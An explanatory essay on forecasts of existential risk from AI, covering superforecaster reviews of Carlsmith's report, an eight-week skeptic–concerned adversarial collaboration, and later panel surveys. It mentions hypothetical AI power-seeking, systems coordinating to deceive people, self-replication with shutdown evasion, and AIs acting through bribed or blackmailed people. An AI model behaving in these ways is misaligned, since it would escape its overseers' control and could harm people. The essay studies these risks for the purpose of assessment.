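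The fifth premise asked how likely disempowerment is once a trillion-dollar failure has already happened. AI Expert 4 answered 5% and AI Expert 9 answered 15%, each the same as that expert's stated total. This could be coincidence, but both may have thought the question asked how likely disempowerment is overall. If others made the same mistake, the low median on this premise is partly an artifact of the questionnaire. AI Expert 4 chose not to publish the written review, so readers can't check it for an explanation.

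### Does splitting the argument lower the estimate?

People concerned about AI risk object that multiplying the probabilities of several premises can make the total too low, an error sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may hesitate to give very high probabilities to individual premises, and they may not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. Small errors then compound. Someone who gives each of six premises 80% gets a total of 26%, while someone who gives each 95% gets 74%.

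Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report separately, thinks its six steps lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity (*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). The harder requirement for safety is that none of a growing number of developers ever deploys a system that does. Readers who consider one system at a time may therefore underestimate the risk.

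Good Judgment raised this concern with its reviewers by asking whether multiplying their answers gave a number much different from their direct estimate. Five totals in the spreadsheet clearly differ from the product, and four of those are higher, as expected if multiplying gives too low an estimate. But thirteen people accepted a total that matched the product, and some of those totals are tiny.

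The objection may have some force on the fifth premise. If the first four premises have come true, developers have deployed dangerous systems despite every precaution, and those systems have already done enormous harm. Forecasters who pictured something closer to the present world would have underestimated the chance of disempowerment. But a trillion-dollar disaster is also the kind of event most likely to make governments act. The 5% figure alone doesn't show which of these considerations a forecaster had in mind.

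### AI experts and non-experts

If skeptics doubted the argument because they knew too little about AI, the reviewers who called themselves AI experts should have given higher estimates than the others. Their median total was slightly lower, at about 0.15% against 0.35% for the non-experts. These are the medians of their answers when working alone, counting only numerical ones:

| Premise | 10 AI experts | 11 non-experts |
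|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 90% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 14% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 14% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 97% |
| Stated total | 0.15% | 0.35% |

The difference in the totals is too small to mean much. The non-expert figure leaves out three people who answered "Less than 1%", "Well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%". If all three belong at the bottom of the list, the non-expert median falls to 0.2%. The experts' totals also varied widely, from zero to 15%, with three at 5% or more and four below 0.05%.

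The individual premises are more informative. The AI experts were more likely than the others to think that APS systems are coming and that aligning them is hard, as one would expect if knowing the field makes those claims more convincing. But they gave a much lower chance of high-impact failures. They also disagreed with the non-experts on the last premise, where most non-experts agreed with Carlsmith that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Knowledge of AI has little obvious bearing on that question. A few of the experts' answers, such as 0.1%, are so low that they may reflect another misreading, although a person with unusual values could mean them literally.

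These are also self-described experts, and all of them were superforecasters first, so the comparison cannot substitute for one between superforecasters and working AI researchers.

### Other readers of the same report

Twelve other people, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters, had reviewed Carlsmith's report through a nearly identical survey. Their median estimate of the risk was about 3%, but individual estimates varied widely. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, put the risk above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%.

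Thorstad gave 75% to the first premise and 98% to the sixth, but only 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. His objection was specific: he wanted more positive argument for the claim that agents with different goals would converge on seeking power. His numbers may be wildly overconfident, but it is hard to attribute them to ignorance of the arguments.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, arrived at 0.5% for different reasons. He thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI progress suddenly exploded or the systems coordinated to deceive people for a long time. He also thought uncorrected systems would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and perhaps better.

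Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, reached a very different result from the same report. Most members had read at least part of it or watched a presentation of it, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. In 2022, eleven of them put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25% in aggregate, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Lifland, who helped start the group, had expected a lot of skepticism from them.

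The 25% covers thirty more years than the Good Judgment figure and concerns takeover, a broader event than existential catastrophe. Selection also accounts for some of the gap, since the group recruited some members through social connections and several were heavily involved in effective altruism. Among the five who were not heavily involved when they joined, the aggregate was 14%, still far above 1%. Five people are too few to establish what a typical skilled forecaster would conclude, but the contrast shows that careful forecasters can read the same report and reach estimates more than tenfold apart.

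### What reading the report changed

Nobody asked the superforecasters for their estimates before they read the report. If their median had been 0.1% beforehand, the report made them considerably more worried, which would give some support to the view that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but if it had been 3%, the report made them less worried. The tournament's figures can't replace the missing estimates, because they come from other people and use narrower definitions of disaster than Carlsmith's.

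The median total rose from 0.3% to 1% between September 2022 and May 2023. Discussion could have caused the rise, but so could the addition of twelve new people or OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period. A few people changing their minds could also have shifted the median, because there were at most 33 people and their answers differed by factors of millions.

The superforecasters gave a higher figure on a related question. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they put a 6% chance on loss of control over it causing human extinction or drastically curtailing humanity's future potential by 2200. On the same assumption, superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The 6% covers a broader outcome and another hundred years, which might explain the whole gap. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who gave 1% for 2070 did not necessarily believe humans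 would keep control forever.

The Good Judgment group also gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports 13% from the tournament's superforecasters, who used a different definition of AGI. The gap could arise because people who study a long report on AI take the technology more seriously, but the wording of the question could equally explain it.

### Carlsmith's response

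Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. The arguments in the written reviews hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on distant questions where they have little track record. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people who had looked at the subject would think the risk was lower than he did.

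The superforecasters had read Carlsmith's arguments and still gave much lower estimates than he did. If keeping one's position after reading the other side's case were evidence of bias, it would count against Carlsmith too. He did not accuse the reviewers of bias or of failing to understand him. He says he became somewhat more skeptical of his own view because superforecasters generally reach lower numbers than his "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments".

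Carlsmith also explains why he had to lower his estimate at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised it, lower numbers must reduce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that he began at 10%, thought there was an 80% chance that they would come out below him, and would have risen to 14% if they had not. His possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 10%, so the lower result should take him to 9% (0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9 = 10). Someone who expected the superforecasters' answer can therefore treat it as real evidence and still change their estimate very little. Carlsmith had not written down a forecast of the result beforehand, and says only that he thinks he would have considered a result below his own estimate more likely.

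## An eight-week exchange between skeptics and the concerned

When people complained that the tournament's participants had hardly argued, Karger pointed to a smaller follow-up in which 22 people discussed only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find and test the source of their disagreement. Such projects usually require each side to describe the other's view fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change its mind.

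### Who took part and what they did

The researchers chose eleven skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the staff or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. The researchers found the eleven concerned participants mostly through recommendations. Staff at Open Philanthropy suggested names, and the researchers then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew AI well, including people at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. The researchers expected each of these recruits to put the risk above 10%.

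Recruiting this way creates a selection effect, because the skeptics had already spent months in the tournament and still gave estimates below 1%. Anyone it had persuaded to go higher was ineligible. The project could therefore test whether confirmed, articulate skeptics change their minds under sustained argument, but a typical skeptic might be easier to persuade.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. As in the tournament, a future in which billions of people live under permanent AI control would not count.

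Before the discussions began, the skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, on why AI might make this the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Both groups debated on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might bring them closer together. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.

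The institute paid by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some people worked longer without pay. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Part of the difference came from the skeptics' extra reading and sessions, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

### The forecasts before and after

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
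|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell.

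Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but few of the six credited the skeptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and three said that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which a discussion could well have prompted. The fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't meet the study's definition of catastrophe, and so may have been no less worried. The sixth gave no reason.

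The strict definition of catastrophe does not explain the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic put the chance at 1% and the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

### Did each side understand the other?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, had offered unfamiliarity as an explanation for the tournament's result. He thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little for even a smart person to absorb them. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues made such explanations their first hypothesis, that disagreement persisted because people engaged too little, the wrong people took part, or the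 two sides misunderstood each other.

To check how well each side understood the other, the researchers ended the project with a survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared each group's arguments for its own position with the arguments its opponents gave for that position.

The lists mostly matched. Both groups said that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard even for an AI that kills many people, that theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real examples, and that people will probably manage to control the systems. Both said that concerned people point to the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless. Both also mentioned instrumental convergence, the name for Carlsmith's point that almost any goal gives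 an agent reasons to seek power.

But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments did not include the first one on that group's own list. The missing argument is that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

The omission matters because the argument reverses the skeptics' main point. One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, explained that skeptics list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned do the same with the steps that lead to survival. To use invented figures, if extinction requires four events with a 30% chance each, the risk is below 1%. But if survival requires four events with an 80% chance each, the chance of survival is only 41%, and the risk is 59%. Someone who knows only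 the first calculation will think the concerned believe in a long and improbable series of events.

The omission is still weak evidence that the skeptics didn't know the argument. Each person named only three arguments, so they had to leave some out. At least one skeptic had heard the argument from a concerned participant, who told him on a call that there are many ways the future could go and "very few of them leave humans alive".

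The concerned group's summary had gaps too. The skeptics' own list included the claims that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and that there is little evidence AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. Neither claim is in the list that the researchers drew from the concerned group's answers, although two concerned participants mentioned how long it takes to put new technology to work in the economy. Timing was one of the largest differences between the groups, so if omissions are a sign of misunderstanding, the concerned group also misunderstood something important.

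The test was also fairly easy. A person can repeat three arguments after reading one good article without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and the researchers themselves judged whether the lists matched. They concede that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. In the final survey, seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants on both sides thought the others had misunderstood them or had their facts wrong.

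Rosenberg and colleagues call their results "moderate evidence" against the first hypothesis, which seems about right. These skeptics had spent 80 hours on AI risk, with assigned reading chosen by people who take the risk seriously, specialists to question, and phone calls with opponents. If 80 hours is too little to count as familiarity, then very few people on either side of the debate are familiar with the other side's arguments.

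Adversarial collaborations in other fields often end without agreement too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. Many of them had new experimental results to consider, while the people debating AI had only each other's arguments and the news.

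### Cruxes and the value of information

The participants' main job was to find cruxes. The researchers wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, so that people could see the answers long before 2100. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned 33 of these into precise questions. Each participant spent about ten minutes on each of the 33, and about an hour on each of four questions.

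For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their risk estimate if it did. The researchers calculated the estimate each person should hold if it did not, and used these figures to measure the "value of information", meaning how much a person can expect to learn about the risk from the answer.

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 some AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and says she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to about 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 20% (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20). So she expects her estimate to move by about 5.6 percentage points on average.

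The researchers measured changes in estimates on a logarithmic scale because they think going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than going from 15% to 18%. If *p* is Alice's present estimate and *q* her new one, the value of an answer is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), using base-10 logarithms. A "yes" is worth about 0.0080 to her and a "no" about 0.0027, for a weighted average of 0.0045. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217. The question is therefore worth about 2% as much to Alice as certainty would be, about the same share as the best questions provided for the median concerned participant.

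Skeptics' figures for the value of information are much smaller, partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. A low value of information is therefore not evidence that a skeptic is closed-minded.

### What would move each side

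These are the median answers on the most revealing questions. The starting medians were 0.1% for skeptics and 25% for the concerned.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: risk if it does | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
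| AIs kill people in two separate events, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| An AI, acting by itself, heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
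| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The skeptics said that several kinds of evidence would raise their estimates of the risk about tenfold, but they expected not to see it. They wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous. They gave little weight to theory, so a theoretical solution to alignment would do little to reassure them, since the theoretical problem had not alarmed them much.

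After two deadly events caused by AI, the skeptics' estimates would rise only to 1.3%, while the concerned group's median would fall to 17%. The researchers asked about this scenario twice. When participants had only ten minutes, the concerned group's median rose to 37%. When they had an hour, individual answers in that group ranged from 6% to 90%. Deaths caused by AI would show that the systems are dangerous, but they might also provoke governments into acting while there was still time. People who agree about the facts can disagree about which effect is larger.

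Nearly all the participants agreed that evidence of self-replication would be a bad sign. Only one skeptic, James, doubted that self-replication abilities were very likely to be dangerous. He pointed out that a system might only barely have them, that it could have them without aiming to harm anyone, and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would ignore it if the researchers changed their minds. One, called Gus, said that these researchers think very differently from him, so if they can't convince him now, he might not follow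 them later.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign that new evidence had appeared, which is reasonable when a person trusts some people's judgement more than others'. Someone who only wanted to agree with her group would give the same answers, and the study couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Some popular topics hardly affected people's estimates of the risk. The median person in each camp would not change her estimate if AI became a partisan issue, if the US government required testing before release, or if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030. Many saw little connection between growth and the risk, or thought 4% growth too ordinary to be much evidence.

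The two groups also disagreed about future economic growth, but participants were split on what fast growth would imply about the risk from AI. The median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the skeptics, and the highest skeptic forecast was below the lowest concerned one. Ten people said that such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI well enough to profit from it, while others thought it would show that dangerous systems were near.

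### How much the best crux would settle

The researchers also measured how far the answer to each question would bring a skeptic and a concerned person together, for all 121 possible pairs. The most effective question was about evaluators finding self-replication and shutdown evasion, and it named ARC Evals (now METR), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, it was the best question for 49 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven.

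For the middle pair in this ranking, it would close only about 5% of the gap. Blake, a skeptic, began at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, began at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities by 2030, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap in percentage points. If evaluators did not find them, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Both thought the second outcome more likely. Weighting the two outcomes by a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by roughly one percentage point.

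Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned worrying less after years pass without the evidence appearing. The skeptics would change their views more than the concerned only if something happened that the skeptics thought very unlikely. Some pairs would converge much more than Blake and Yael, and others would disagree more than before. The question would settle about 23% of the disagreement between a skeptic at 1.1% and a concerned participant at 30%.

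There may be better questions that nobody thought of. Several surprising events together might change people's views more than any one of them would, but the researchers did not ask about combinations. It is also possible that nothing people can learn by 2030 would settle a dispute about 2100.

People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet during the same eight weeks several of them lowered their estimates because politicians were paying attention. The researchers also discarded thirteen answers, about 2%, because the probabilities contradicted each other. Most of the questions resolve by 2030, and AI developments since 2023 already bear on some of them. If a question resolves and a participant doesn't change her estimate as she said she would, she may be biased,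 or she may have predicted her own reaction badly in ten minutes.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Near the end, one participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The researchers listed extinction caused by AI, whether through human misuse, an AI's intention or an accident, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. They then asked for the chance of at least one of these happening in each period:

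| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The skeptics' periods add up to more than 30% because each figure is a separate median.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. The result counts against the idea that skeptics find the danger absurd. One skeptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

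But the two groups agree less than their totals suggest. The list includes poor human well-being caused by people misusing AI, which someone can expect without accepting any argument about power-seeking machines. The median probability of an AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among the skeptics and 12% among the concerned, a 600-fold difference. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the totals would also be close if both groups simply felt that a lot can go wrong in that time.

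Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen.

The researchers called three of the skeptics to ask what would take so long. These and other skeptics expected some important tasks to go on needing people, as driving has despite years of work on self-driving cars. They thought robots would improve more slowly than software, and that an AI needs physical capabilities to accumulate power. Some expected developers to run short of useful training data. Others thought companies or governments might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant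 gave it 4%. The concerned replied that an AI could act through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed, and that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself.

As in the tournament, objections to particular premises don't rule out bias, but the people raising them have considered powerful AI.

### Slow change, long arguments and personality

Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the disagreement predates AI and extends beyond it. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future usually prove wrong. The concerned often reasoned from the example of earlier humans, a more intelligent species whose arrival on new continents was followed by the extinction of many large mammals. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought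 it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will soon be wiped out, while the concerned thought it was the claim that humans will remain safe alongside machines much smarter than they are.

The concerned also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments like Carlsmith's. Gus said he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat them with great skepticism. Rosenberg and colleagues remark that this difference may frustrate both sides, because the concerned want a refutation of a particular step while the skeptics keep replying that the distant future is hard to predict.

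Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this difference means. One said it shouldn't count as a difference in worldview without evidence that the concerned trust such arguments on other subjects too. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the difference came from the debate itself, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the record. The concerned would then need longer arguments even if they had no special liking for them.

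A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it did not help the concerned, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is good reason to make them. If an argument fails to persuade smart people with a record of good predictions, he said, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He also thought the concerned had more to lose by changing their minds, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

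The point about long arguments has some merit, but the superforecasters' records come from short-range questions, where assuming that little will change often works well. The two groups disagree in part about whether that assumption also works for a technology without precedent. The charge about motives also depends on how superforecasters see themselves, since someone proud of resisting hype has something to lose by giving in to it.

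The researchers also noticed possible personality differences. The skeptics spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and answered email more readily, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned might score higher on openness to experience, the trait associated with curiosity about new ideas. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, and recruitment could explain much of what the researchers saw. The skeptics had all stuck with a long tournament that about half of its experts quit, and the researchers had picked them partly for being careful and cooperative.

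## Whether forecasters changed their minds as AI advanced

In the tournament and the eight-week exchange, people changed their minds little in response to each other's arguments. AI has improved a great deal since then, which allows a separate test. A skeptic who has reasons for her low estimate should raise it when evidence against those reasons arrives, while a dogmatic skeptic would explain the evidence away.

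A skeptic can keep the same estimate without being dogmatic. If she expected AI to improve, she learns little when it does, and the median skeptic in the exchange already expected very capable AI this century. She may also never have regarded AI's abilities as a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists progress in many AI capabilities among the topics that did not seem to be strong cruxes. The fair test is whether a skeptic's estimate changes when something she named in advance happens, and by about as much as she said it would.

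### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The Forecasting Research Institute apparently counts a question once for each date it covers, which would explain why other accounts give a total of 59.) The institute published the scores in September 2025 and summarises them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

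Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

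| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Each result favours the experts by odds of between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent. All four depended on how fast AI models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would probably miss on every question. The combined evidence is therefore much weaker than 65 to 1, though stronger than any one result.

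This gives some support to the view that skepticism reflects unfamiliarity, because people who knew more about AI forecast its progress better. It also fits Peter McCluskey's recollection that many superforecasters in the tournament had taken recent progress for the usual hype. But these questions were about what AI would be able to do, and superforecasters and experts had disagreed much more about the consequences.

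### Accuracy and risk estimates

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI, but larger errors on climate technology offset that advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

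The scoring method can also hide large differences between forecasts of surprising events. Under the Brier score, someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance scores 0.95, and someone who gave it 8.6% scores 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, although the second person thought the event nearly four times as likely.

Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that always predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Many skeptics in the eight-week exchange started from a similar assumption, that the world changes slowly. The results suggest that this assumption is a good starting point for most questions, but it led forecasters to underestimate AI progress.

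The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy to check whether more accurate forecasters gave different risk estimates. Accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of each long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant, so neither camp can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. This also weakens an inference from the tournament's reciprocal scores, which showed that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. However, the accuracy score combines AI with bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons, so it could hide a link between accuracy on AI in particular and views on AI risk.

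Scoring these forecasts doesn't show whether the participants have since changed their minds, because they made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

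### The same people nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to track changes in opinion. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes it as a three-year survey. The panel has 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public, and AI experts who include computer scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

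The first survey asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards rank at 7 on this scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and reported the results in June in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These are the average answers of people who took part both times:

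| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025, superforecasters most often thought level 7, a "technology of the decade", was likeliest. By 2026, they most often chose level 8, a "technology of the century". People who had underestimated AI and were responding to evidence would move this way, but dogmatic people would not.

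Most individuals changed their answers only slightly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Some of those changes are probably noise, since people rarely give identical answers to a vague question nine months apart.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) explains that a group's forecast can shift solely because different people are answering, which is why it matters to compare the same people over time. It also follows individual forecasters on the concerned side. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, moved their expected date for artificial general intelligence later, and in 2026 they moved it earlier again. People who only wanted to sound the alarm would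 have had no reason to move the date later.

The panel's superforecasters no longer predict slower AI progress than the experts do. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did, but that tournament used a different definition and different participants.

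Both groups may still be expecting too little. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had between them already solved three, so solving five was a smaller advance than it seemed. The experts' forecast was still too low, which makes it hard to treat underestimating AI progress as a fault found only in skeptics.

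A forecaster could move from 7 to 9 on Silver's scale, expecting AI to matter more, and still think it no more dangerous than before. In the spring 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the following summer's survey, in which the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow.

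### Risk estimates in 2026

The spring survey had no question about catastrophe, but the next one, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did. It used the tournament's threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Earlier surveys seem to have covered other subjects, so the panel has only one measurement of this risk, which is not yet enough to tell whether anyone's estimate has changed.

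The institute asked for estimates under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers, shown here beside those of the 30 AI experts in the 2022 tournament:

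| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2022 AI experts, no scenario | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Without assuming a scenario, the 2026 experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Given the selection effects among the tournament's experts, the drop from 5% in 2022 to 2% is more likely to reflect a change in who answered than experts becoming less worried as AI improved. Lower estimates from a broader group of experts would support the suspicion that selection had raised the tournament's expert median.

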